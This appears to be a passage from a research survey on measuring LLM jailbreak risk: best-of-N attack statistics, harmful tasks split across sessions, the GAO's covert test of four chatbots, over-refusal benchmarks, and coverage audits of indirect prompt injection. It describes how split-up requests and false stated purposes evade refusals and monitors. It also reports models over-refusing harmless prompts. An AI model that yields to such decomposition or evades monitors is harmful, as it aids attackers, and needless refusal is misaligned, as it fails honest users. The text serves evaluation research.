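An ASR of 5% per independent attempt becomes about 40% over ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but only if every request is equally vulnerable. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary from one request to another. They describe the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, α and β. The average chance per attempt is α / (α + β), and for a large number of attempts N:

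ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C / Nᵅ

C is a constant that depends on α and β. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success and extra attempts help less. With α = 0.4 and β = 7.6, for example, the average success rate is still 5% per attempt, but the ASR is about 29% after ten attempts, 66% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the ASR would be above 99% after 100 attempts.

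The actual ASR after repeated attempts can be far lower than the simple formula predicts. Song and colleagues ran CoSafe, an older set of scripted conversations, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With one judge, the ASR was 5.9% after one attempt and 13.4% after ten, while the formula, which assumes all requests are equally vulnerable, predicts about 46% after ten. With another judge, the ASR was 55.7% after just one attempt, so changing the judge raised the ASR far more than adding nine attempts did.

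More attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small changes to the text did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. Their prediction method can estimate such effects without running every attempt. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25, according to its introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points.

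*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a figure for N attempts is meaningful only if either the prompt or the system's response varies between attempts. Sending one prompt ten times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt.

Researchers don't always count repeated attempts the same way, either. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as successfully attacked only if every attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will almost certainly succeed, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%. Counting any success is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker usually needs only one. The number of attempts is also a rough measure of how much effort an attack takes.

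### Requests split across conversations and accounts

A test of split-up requests needs difficult tasks. If a weak model with no safety training could do the whole task, an attacker would have little reason to ask a better-protected model for the parts. Brown and colleagues therefore made 50 multiple-choice biology questions that Claude models refused to answer and weak models usually got wrong.

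GPT-5 correctly answered only 1.3% of the questions when asked directly, mainly because it refused most of them. When the researchers split up the questions, its success rate rose to 45.3% with one method and 50.6% with another. Guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so these rates somewhat overstate how much the model helped. Splitting made less difference for OpenAI's o3-mini, which answered 77.7% correctly when asked directly and about 82% when the questions were split.

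Agents can carry out the parts of a task, not just explain them. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks in areas such as data theft and financial crime. They gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then in parts. They cleared the conversation after every part to imitate an attacker who uses separate accounts, but changes to files and databases remained.

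Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split into parts, the same agents refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. They fully completed 42.7% to 68.3% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones. Most of the other split tasks failed because the agent made mistakes, so success rates could rise as agents improve. This isn't certain, because Claude Opus 5 completed fewer tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

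These failures are not all the models' fault. Three safety filters labelled about 97% of the parts harmless when they saw them separately, and an agent that refused such work would be of little use to honest customers. The company running the service has a better chance of seeing the pattern because it can compare requests over time. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend tracking each user's history, but an attacker can switch accounts to evade a defence that tracks each account separately.

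Giving a monitor a longer history doesn't guarantee that it will detect an attack. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested one monitor that read each session alone and another that read the messages from all sessions together. Both monitors' detection rates fell by about half when the harmful pattern was visible mainly across sessions. The rate fell less for a third monitor, which kept only the 50 fragments it ranked as most important. This is early evidence from two test sets of 54 scenarios each and monitors from a single family of models. Azarafrooz works for a security company, Intrinsec AI.

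### Deciding where the harm begins

When no message is harmful on its own, a judge needs a rule about what the user or agent may do over the whole sequence. Azarafrooz wrote separate rules for seven kinds of agent. The one for customer support forbids revealing internal systems, so the same series of questions could be ordinary work for an engineer's assistant and a violation for a customer-support agent.

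The judge may also have to identify when the harm began, because an alarm after an agent has sent out stolen data is too late. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts, including some where a request is split into parts. They credit a monitor only if its first alarm comes between when the agent first commits to something harmful and the action that completes the harmful aim.

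The labels for where the split-up requests start are uncertain. Language models chose them, with no human annotators, and when two different models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. A benchmark with labels like these can't measure a monitor's timing very precisely.

The monitors still clearly tended to raise the alarm too early. With false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the harmful split-up requests. But even the best-timed monitor in the main test raised its first alarm within the correct period only about half the time. Counting alarms up to four messages early as correct improved the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points.

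Monitors also raised alarms when the agent had refused to do harm. When Pramod and colleagues changed transcripts so that the agent refused at the first harmful step, most monitoring models still raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of cases. A company that automatically blocked users based on these alarms would often do so after the agent had already refused.

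## Requests whose harm depends on who is asking: the GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan terrorist attacks, though all four refused at first. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes the results but leaves out the prompts. Most of the experiments so far tested models through software, whereas the GAO tested the products the public uses, including any filters and account checks the companies had added.

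### Four products, one test each

The GAO picked the four most used platforms and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The published results identify the platforms only by the letters A to D, so readers can't tell which product gave which answers.

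The investigators began with prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. According to Brinsa's (2026) account of the full report in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, none of these worked on any of the four platforms. They then improvised, basing each message on the platform's last answer, and got what they wanted from all four. The GAO says only that the investigators used common ways of getting around safeguards.

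A benchmark made of those prewritten prompts would have given all four products a perfect score, even though they helped plan attacks involving the same subjects in the same season. The test is a rare side-by-side trial of static and adaptive prompts on commercial products, but it wasn't a controlled comparison. The investigators may have sent many more improvised messages than prewritten ones, so persistence could explain part of the difference.

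The attacks took little money or expertise. The investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with free accounts and later paid for ordinary subscriptions to three of the services to get higher usage limits. They had planned to stop testing a platform if it produced no potentially workable information within 24 working hours, but each test took less than 12.

Experts then helped check the answers, which most benchmarks don't offer. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and looked into whether buying the suggested materials would trigger a report to the authorities. Because of safety concerns and limited time, they couldn't verify every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that they also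 found errors, including roads in the wrong place.

The GAO called the information "viable" if a person would probably be able to carry out a plan based on it. Information could meet this standard even if the attack would fail, since success also depends on the weather, the traffic and the police. The information wasn't new, but the GAO says on its summary page that the platforms assembled it within hours, when the work would otherwise take weeks or months. Measuring how much time they actually save would require a second group to do the same task with only a search engine.

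All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify the findings. It also objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Only a repeat of the test could show whether the improvements worked. The GAO was right not to publish its techniques, but this makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the test.

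### What four successes can establish

The GAO warned that its sample was not statistically significant. *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an AI-written comparison of the news coverage, found that only some reports included this warning. The data for each platform are one success in one attempt. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with such investigators succeeding anywhere from 5% to 100% of the time.

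The four tests covered four products and two subjects, so they didn't all sample the same thing. If they had, the lower bound would be about 47%, because 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. Even a precise figure would describe government investigators who had a working day or more. It wouldn't measure how many people with harmful aims try this, how soon they give up or how often a company stops them.

The test does establish the narrower point that these products did not reliably withhold such help from a patient user in spring 2026. One failure per product is enough to show this.

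Companies can also act on an account after the conversation, which a benchmark of prompts and answers doesn't measure. Brinsa writes that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. In all three cases the investigators already had the information, though a suspension might still have hindered someone who needed more help.

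OpenAI's reply to the GAO shows how much the result depends on what the tester counts. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policies. A benchmark that graded each response separately would report an ASR of 0.9%, while the GAO counted the whole exchange as a failure. These results are compatible, because if each response independently had a 0.9% chance of falling short, a set of 325 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that did. Much of the useful information may also have come from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable on their own, like the harmless-looking parts of a split-up task.

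### The same question from different people

According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said in an interview that current AI cannot work out the motive behind a question. People often can't either when they have only the question to go on. A locksmith, a tenant who has lost her keys and a burglar could all ask how to open the same lock. Many requests about chemistry, medicine and computer security are dual-use in this way, meaning the same answer can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

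A model has to respond in the same way to everyone who sends the same words in the same setting, so it is really choosing a policy for a crowd. Let π be the share of those people who mean harm, B the benefit of answering an honest person and H the extra harm from answering a malicious one. On a simple cost-benefit view, answering is the better policy when:

(1 − π) × B > π × H

If one asker in 1,000 is malicious, the model should answer unless the harm from helping that person, H, is at least 999 times the benefit of helping one of the others. The lock request passes this test easily, but a request about a bomb is much less likely to. H counts only the harm that the answer adds, so it is small when a malicious person could find the same information in a library. The GAO's finding makes H harder to judge, because combining public facts into a plan can add harm even if none of them is secret.

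Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants the model to behave, uses similar reasoning. It says that some tasks are dangerous enough that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million could cause harm with them, while others are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because so little harm could result.

A benchmark with one correct answer per prompt can't score the lock question well. Marking refusal as correct penalizes a model for helping the tenant, while marking compliance as correct rewards it for helping the burglar. HarmBench leaves such requests out, but the GAO's experience suggests that a patient attacker would send similar ones.

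### Tests for refusing too much

Test designers first tackled an easier version of the problem, harmless requests that sound dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built *XSTest* from 250 harmless prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful ones that resemble them. One version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. These results are dated, but they showed that a model could look very safe and still be irritating to use.

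The reason to include harmless prompts is clear from a made-up comparison of four models:

| Model | Unsafe answers to 100 harmful prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 |
| Cautious | 2 | 30 |
| Discerning | 4 | 3 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 |

When a test uses only harmful prompts, the model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, although it is useless, and the cautious model beats the discerning one. But users might send 10,000 alarming-sounding requests, of which only 100 are harmful. The cautious model would then give two unsafe answers and refuse 2,970 harmless requests, while the discerning one would give four unsafe answers and refuse 297. Which of the two is better depends on what the unsafe answers contain. Refusing 2,673 more harmless requests to prevent two unsafe answers would be absurd if the answers were insults,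 but most people would probably accept it if they gave help with a biological weapon.

Later over-refusal sets are much larger. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had language models write 80,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts for *OR-Bench*. They found a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 between how often models refused toxic prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. For most of the models they tested, a higher refusal rate on toxic prompts therefore reflected general caution more than a better ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

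These sets don't cover the lock question, however. Every XSTest prompt has one correct answer that a careful reader can work out. For example, stopping a Python process hurts nobody. Careful reading can't settle the lock question, because the missing fact is about the person who sent it. A model could therefore score perfectly on XSTest and HarmBench and still have no sensible policy for dual-use requests.

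AILuminate distinguishes naive users from slightly skilled ones by how they ask, not by whether they have a legitimate reason. It includes no user, such as a nurse or locksmith, whom the model should help more than a stranger. The benchmark also counts only unsafe answers, so a system that refused every prompt would earn a grade of Excellent.

AILuminate's rules limit what an answer may contain, so the judge doesn't have to guess who was asking. For example, an answer may describe a violent crime but not enable one. These rules work best when legitimate and malicious users need different details, and fail when both need the same ones.

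### Grading how much an answer helps

Many answers fall between full help and a flat refusal. A model might give the tenant general information about how locksmiths open doors and advice on proving that she lives there, without instructions for picking the lock. A judge that can only choose between "complied" and "refused" has to give this answer one of those labels, and two reasonable judges could easily choose differently.

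Röttger and colleagues already had a third label, partial refusal. StrongREJECT gives no credit for a jailbreak if the answer is too vague to use. One of the four companies in the GAO's test, which FedScoop doesn't name, made a similar distinction privately. It told the agency that about a third of its responses to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user toward something less harmful. Walsh replied that this almost showed off the safeguards, but that the investigators had still got the information they were after.

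OpenAI has built graded answers into training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe how the company trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety policies allow, where earlier models had mostly chosen between complying and refusing. In simplified form, each answer in training earned a reward of:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, and both scores run from 0 to 1. For example, with invented scores, full lock-picking instructions might get 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, for a reward of 0.3. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. The general answer with advice for the tenant might get 0.6 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.54, the highest of the three. A completely unsafe answer gets a reward of 0, however useful it is.

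Answers that vary in how much detail they give suit dual-use questions better than a choice between refusing and complying, but a patient attacker can follow up on a partial answer. A tester would therefore also have to assess what someone could do with all the information in the conversation. The GAO did something close to this, and needed a bomb squad commander to do it.

### Whether a stated purpose should change the answer

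People often tell a chatbot why they want something. The case for believing them is that most are telling the truth, and a model that ignores context will fail nurses, security researchers and novelists every day while only hindering a few liars. Writers on this subject also debate responsibility, since someone who lies to get help bears much of the blame for the result, though that matters less when the result is a bombing the company could have prevented.

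Brinsa uses the GAO's results to argue the opposing case, that a safeguard based on stated intent depends on information the attacker supplies. Anyone can claim to be an engineer, and the model has no way to check.

How much a claim is worth as evidence depends on who tends to make it. By Bayes' rule:

odds of malice after the claim = odds before × (share of malicious askers who make it / share of honest askers who make it)

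Suppose that one asker in 1,000 is malicious and that 20% of honest askers mention their job. If only 5% of malicious askers invent a job, the claim cuts the chance of malice from 0.1% to 0.025%, and the model has good reason to be more helpful. If 80% invent one because they have heard that it works, the claim raises the chance to 0.4%. When a certain story gets more help from a model, attackers have a reason to tell it, and the story loses its value as evidence. A purpose that appears only after a refusal is especially suspect, although honest people also explain themselves when a chatbot turns them down.

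Much of the disagreement shrinks when severity is taken into account. Answering the lock request is still reasonable even if the chance of malice rises fourfold, because it only reaches 0.4%. For a bomb, no unverified statement should be enough, since even a 0.025% chance of malice is too high. The hard cases are in between, including much of computer security, where both professionals and criminals need detailed help. In those cases, a company could ask for proof outside the conversation, such as a verified employer, and give users who provide it a less restricted service. This shifts the problem to people who can't provide such proof, including students and independent researchers.

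Benchmarks can test part of this by keeping the question the same and changing the context. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) puts each questionable request into different described settings, some safe and some unsafe. The setting significantly changed whether people thought the model should answer, and several commercial models were too reluctant to answer in the safe ones. But the people judging knew the described setting was true. A chatbot isn't told whether an undercover investigator's claims are true, so a test for that situation would also need to include false claims and check which answers the chatbot gives in response.

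## Counting which kinds of attack the benchmarks test

A benchmark may leave out many things, including false claims about who is asking. In a coverage audit, researchers look for such gaps by listing the known attacks, sorting them into types and checking which types any benchmark tests. An unusually large audit published in May 2026 found that three well-known benchmarks together covered 6 of 24 combinations of aim and technique. For harmful requests, that figure understates coverage in one way and overstates it in another.

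### From 932 papers to 24 cells

The auditors started with 932 research papers on attacks, published between 2023 and April 2026, from a public database. They used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the named attacks, which produced 6,366 mentions. Researchers often use different names for the same attack. For example, the automated method that Zou and colleagues tested on AdvBench had as many as 29. After merging duplicates, the auditors had 2,521 groups of attacks.

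They then matched these groups to a list of 507 types, dropping 161 groups that were too vague, out of scope or not attacks. The papers mentioned 401 of the types, and the auditors included the other 106 because people had documented them elsewhere.

Finally, they placed each type on a grid with four rows for the attacker's aim and six columns for the technique. The aims are to get harmful content, hijack a system or its tools, extract private information, and disrupt the service. If a model writes a malicious program, the attack belongs in the first row, and if the model runs the program, it belongs in the second. The columns depend on which defence would stop the attack:

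| Technique | The attack would fail against a model that... |
|---|---|
| Instructional | always gave its instructions the right order of priority |
| Persuasion | resisted all social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | saw through every disguise or code |
| Cross-modal | was as careful with images and sound as with text |
| Indirect injection | never took orders from the documents and tools it reads |
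| Model internals | had inner workings that nobody could tamper with |

Indirect injection differs from the attacks in earlier sections because the attacker doesn't have to talk to the model. The child looking for her presents could write a note telling the assistant to read out the hiding places, slip it into the family's post, and wait for a parent to ask for a summary of the post.

### Placing the benchmarks on the grid

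The auditors read each benchmark's documentation, listed its attack methods and looked up the cell for each one. They called coverage of a cell full if the benchmark had at least five methods for it or a dedicated set of tests, and partial if it had one to four methods and the cell was not its focus. The three main benchmarks ended up here:

| Aim | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
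|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | HarmBench (partial) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partial) | none | none |
| Hijacking | none | none | none | none | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | none |
| Extracting information | none | none | none | none | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | none |
| Disrupting service | none | none | none | none | none | none |

HarmBench tests whether a model will produce something harmful for its user. InjecAgent and AgentDojo give an agent an ordinary task and plant malicious instructions in what its tools return. HarmBench shares no cell with them because its aim and technique are both different. InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells in the auditors' mapping, although the auditors say that all three benchmarks occupy separate cells.

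HarmBench's four cells and the other two cells add up to 6 of 24, or 25%. Excluding the two cells that HarmBench covers only partially leaves 4 of 24, or 17%. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT changes neither figure, because their attacks fall in cells HarmBench already covers.

Of the 18 cells that no benchmark tests, 14 contain known attacks and four contain none of the 507 attack types. The list also has no attack types in a fifth cell, extracting information by indirect injection, even though two of the audited benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test it.

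### Checks on the labels

Two experts reviewed 200 of the matches Gemini made from attacks' descriptions and judged 92% correct. Most errors put an attack under the wrong type but in the right broad category, which wouldn't affect the grid much. In a separate check on 115 attacks, two experts working independently chose the same type 70.4% of the time and the same cell 86.1% of the time. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, put 80.5% of 200 attacks in the same cell as Gemini and 94.5% in the same row.

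The rows are therefore fairly reliable, but the columns are less so. The two models disagreed most often about whether an attack was persuasion or obfuscation, and next most often about whether it was instructional or obfuscation. HarmBench covers all three of these columns, and moving its three instructional methods to either of the other two would reduce the total from six cells to five. The checks also apply only to the labels on attacks, not to the placement of the benchmarks, which the auditors did by hand.

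An expert who read 13 of the papers found 85 attacks. Gemini had extracted 76 of them, and the nine it missed were all lesser-known. The database also contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey, although the list of types already included the techniques from the other 18.

### What the 25% figure measures

The percentage depends heavily on what the auditors count. About 80% of the 507 types fall in the six covered cells, because most research is about getting models to produce harmful content. But a type can fall in a covered cell without any benchmark testing it. The audit lists 20 methods for HarmBench, so even if each were a different type, HarmBench would test only about 4% of the types.

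The auditors prefer the 25% figure because the 80% figure relies on research attention as a measure of importance. That objection is fair, but counting cells equally doesn't measure importance any better, since a cell counts once whether attackers use it constantly or have never tried it outside a laboratory. Research papers can't be used to tell which attacks are common, because researchers get published for finding something new, while many people who attack chatbots copy an old prompt that works, as the WildChat logs show.

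Some of the empty cells also have little to do with harmful requests. The whole bottom row concerns attacks that slow a service down or run up its costs. In one published attack, reasoning models used up to 46 times as much text to reach answers that were still correct. This is a danger for the company paying the bill, but detecting it requires measuring time and cost, which a judge that checks for harmful answers doesn't do. Many attacks on model internals need access to the model's weights, which users of a closed model such as ChatGPT don't have.

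Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot, including pictures or sound, is mostly limited to the first four techniques. HarmBench at least partly covers all four for harmful content, so it looks almost complete by this standard.

That is too generous, because a cell can count as covered when most of the attacks in it are untested. HarmBench gets full credit for obfuscation because it includes automated methods that search for text the model fails to refuse, but none of these methods turns a request into a poem or a theological debate. The auditors also group multi-turn attacks with role-play and other manipulation, so they probably count them as persuasion. HarmBench gets full credit there for methods that each produce a single final message. The instructional cell even includes requests that HarmBench sends without any disguise.

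One method can be enough to fill a cell. For example, AdvBench gets full credit for obfuscation because Zou and colleagues ran their attack on its requests, although sending those requests as written doesn't test obfuscation.

Benchmarks that test indirect injection can still miss many kinds of it. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) divide indirect injections along nine dimensions with two options each. For example, the injected instruction may be visible to the user or hidden, and may act at once or wait for a condition. They found that most of nine injection benchmarks covered only a small part of the possibilities, and that having thousands of test cases didn't guarantee variety. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 in total. Even together, the benchmarks missed 13% of these, or about 19. There are probably many more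 gaps among the 512 combinations of all nine dimensions.

To check whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues used 40 AgentDojo cases to generate variants with properties they chose. Some variants succeeded where the original cases had failed.

A benchmark's coverage depends on the list of attacks used to measure it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) selects its attacks from a list of 17 mechanisms, all single-turn, so a benchmark could cover the whole list without including a multi-turn conversation.

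### Whether rankings survive a change of route

Gaps in coverage would matter less to a buyer if the models that best resist the tested attacks also best resist the others. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) checked this for indirect injection in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They gave 13 models tasks from AgentDojo's four settings, which include banking and travel. They planted the same malicious text either in what a tool returned, as in the original benchmark, or in the description that tells the model what the tool does, and kept everything else the same.

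These are the average attack success rates (ASRs) for six of the models:

| Model | ASR, text in tool's output | ASR, text in tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the second most resistant of the 13 models by the first route and the least resistant by the second. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so the first ranking was almost no help in predicting the second. The rank correlation, calculated from the averages for all 13 models, is about 0.10, compared with 0.77 between prose and poems in the poetry study and 0.42 between the original and reworded StrongREJECT requests.

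Most models' worst scores were close to their scores on the usual test, which uses the tool-output route. For the median model, the more dangerous route had an ASR only 1.4 percentage points higher than the tool-output route. The mean difference was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the two models that looked safest on the usual test. A buyer who relied on that test would have badly underestimated the risk of attacks on those two.

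In 76.9% of cases, the route that worked better against a model in three of the settings also worked better in the fourth. Testers could therefore try a few attacks by each route and concentrate on the more successful one. But 13 models are too few to show how much this would help, and the method failed when Sakib and colleagues tried to predict a model's weakness from models made by other companies.

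The choice of route also affects how effective a defence looks. On a subset of the banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request to the model cut the ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% for attacks through tool outputs, but the ASR for attacks through tool descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tools from the model stopped every attack by either route, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

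The study covers two routes and one main attack text, so the details may not hold elsewhere. In a small repeat outside AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 each remained more vulnerable through the same route as before, while Llama 3.3 70B switched from tool outputs to descriptions. Sakib and colleagues also give two different confidence intervals for the 44.9%, though both include 50%. The results don't show that rankings for refusing harmful requests are equally unstable, but they do show that a covered cell may reveal little, since both routes are forms of indirect injection and AgentDojo has full credit for that column.

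### Counting harms and datasets

Other researchers have counted the harms that benchmarks cover. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compiled 314 risks named in eight sets of government rules and 16 company policies, and grouped them into 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12 of these categories, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, covered 32. None of the three benchmarks tested automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, although EU, US and Chinese rules all mention them.

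Zeng and colleagues then wrote 5,694 prompts to cover all 314 risks. They made the harmful intention clear in each one, though they also produced versions in unusual dialects and versions that appealed to authority. Their benchmark covers harms much better than HarmBench does but tests far fewer ways of disguising a request. A company could truthfully report that it had tested all the listed risks after testing almost no indirect phrasing.

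A later count, *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks named in the EU's rules. None of the questions were about self-replication, the ability to do AI research or evading human oversight.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks being tested. They classed 170 (81%) as testing only known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of a known problem, five to test for problems known from other fields, and two to find dangers nobody had foreseen. The 81% is partly to be expected, because a fixed set of prompts can hardly test for something its designers haven't thought of. The 68% that use only single-turn tests are easier to criticise, because multi-turn attacks are well known.

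Most of the 210 benchmarks (79%) use pass-or-fail scoring. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by searching conference papers and preprints for keywords, and stopped reading when further papers revealed no new patterns. This is a sensible way to identify problems but a weaker basis for exact percentages, and they describe theirs as indicative. They also included benchmarks for bias, privacy and fairness, so their figures aren't specific to jailbreak tests.

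The main evidence on where prompts come from is *SafetyPrompts*, a review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues of 144 public datasets released up to December 2024. It found that very few contained natural conversations between users and models. Seventy of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who created them. Language models entirely generated 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. English was the only language in 113 of the 144. More than half of those released in 2024 reused older data, so there are fewer separate tests than datasets.

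Companies used few of these datasets. Röttger and colleagues checked the publications that accompanied 29 leading models as of July 2024. Only 13 reported results on any public safety dataset, and the two most popular tests measured whether models repeat common falsehoods and whether they show social bias. An audit of all existing benchmarks therefore overstates how much testing any one model has had, at least in public. Eleven of the releases also used private data, which might have filled some gaps, but outsiders can't check. These findings are more than two years old, and practice may have improved.

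### What a weighted audit would need

A more useful audit would weight each type of attack by how often people use it. As in the calculation of the failure rate in use, let wₖ be the share of real attacks of type k. Let tₖ be 1 if a benchmark tests that type and 0 if not. Then:

weighted coverage = w₁ × t₁ + w₂ × t₂ + … + wₖ × tₖ

Untested attacks could add to the failure rate by at most the difference between this percentage and 100%, as with the untested reworded prompts in the earlier example.

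Nobody has published a reliable count of those shares, and severity matters too. Suppose that 90% of real attacks fall in the six covered cells. Coverage is then 90% when cells are weighted by their share of attacks, compared with 25% when every cell counts equally. If each attack in the other cells could do ten times as much harm as one in the covered cells, the other cells would account for about 53% of the potential harm (1.0 out of 1.9), and the same benchmarks would have a harm-weighted coverage of about 47%.

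Yu and colleagues show how one might use such weights to estimate what copyright-related jailbreaks could cost a chatbot company. They multiply five numbers: GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests, a 1% share of jailbreaks among user queries, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, about 3.65 million queries a year, and average damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they treat as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

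The 1% is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from the count of copied jailbreaks in WildChat, many of which were apparently meant to produce sexual content, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge having no figure for the share involving copyright. If only one jailbreak in 100 involved copyright, the estimate would fall to about $140. The benchmark score is already the most precisely measured part of the calculation, so measuring it more precisely would barely reduce the uncertainty.

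Weighting by type also assumes that attacks of the same type behave alike, but the two routes in AgentDojo did not. An auditor would have to split a type whenever its variants gave very different results, and then find a share for each part. Two companies could also reasonably give the same grid different weights, because an email assistant that remembers old messages faces different injections from a program that summarises one document at a time.

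## Benchmarks that include attacks: MLCommons, FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis

Some newer benchmarks combine harmful requests with attack techniques, so a model can't score well just by refusing direct prompts. A July 2026 test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI research group in Berkeley, shows how adding attacks can change the results. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) first sent 360 harmful requests as written, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one. They then added attacks, and found more than 200 that reliably got past Gemini's safeguards and none that reliably got past GPT's.

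Testers don't agree on how to turn such results into a score. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### The resilience gap

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark as a draft in October 2025. It has a paired design, like the poetry study. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, sent each model 1,200 public AILuminate prompts as written. They then applied every attack tactic to every prompt and sent the results. One LLM judge labelled the answers to both sets, and the resilience gap is the difference:

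resilience gap = share of safe answers to ordinary prompts − share of safe answers under attack

Across 39 models, an average of 79.89% of answers to ordinary prompts were safe, compared with 60.07% under attack, so the share of unsafe answers almost doubled. Every model scored lower under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade, including six that dropped two. The other four kept their grades only because each grade covers a range of scores.

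All 39 were open models, which anyone can download. The team started from the top 100 open models on a public ranking and skipped any that didn't run properly. They published the results without the models' names, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a model.

A small gap doesn't mean a model is safe under attack. Of the 12 hazards, sexual content had the smallest gap, at 6.4 points, but it also had the lowest score under attack, at 52.87%. The models had done badly on the ordinary prompts too, so their scores had less room to fall. Hate had the largest gap, at 25.7 points, yet 63.19% of answers about hate were safe under attack. Goel and colleagues report both scores along with the gap.

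The gap also depends on which tactics the testers include, because every tactic counts equally. Suppose that one tactic lowers a model's score by 40 points and another has no effect. The gap is 20 points. If the testers add two more useless tactics, it falls to 10, although the model hasn't changed. This is a practical problem for version 0.5. Its two strongest tactics had a large effect and its weakest had almost none, while all but one of the tactics made at least one model safer. (Turning prompts into verse, a single tactic, raised the unsafe share by 35 points in the poetry study.)

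Real attackers would soon drop the tactics that failed, so an equal-weight average across tactics probably understates the risk from anyone with a little experience. Goel and colleagues conclude that the tactics should reflect how people attack systems in practice, but that requires counts of real attacks, which are missing.

### Judging errors under attack

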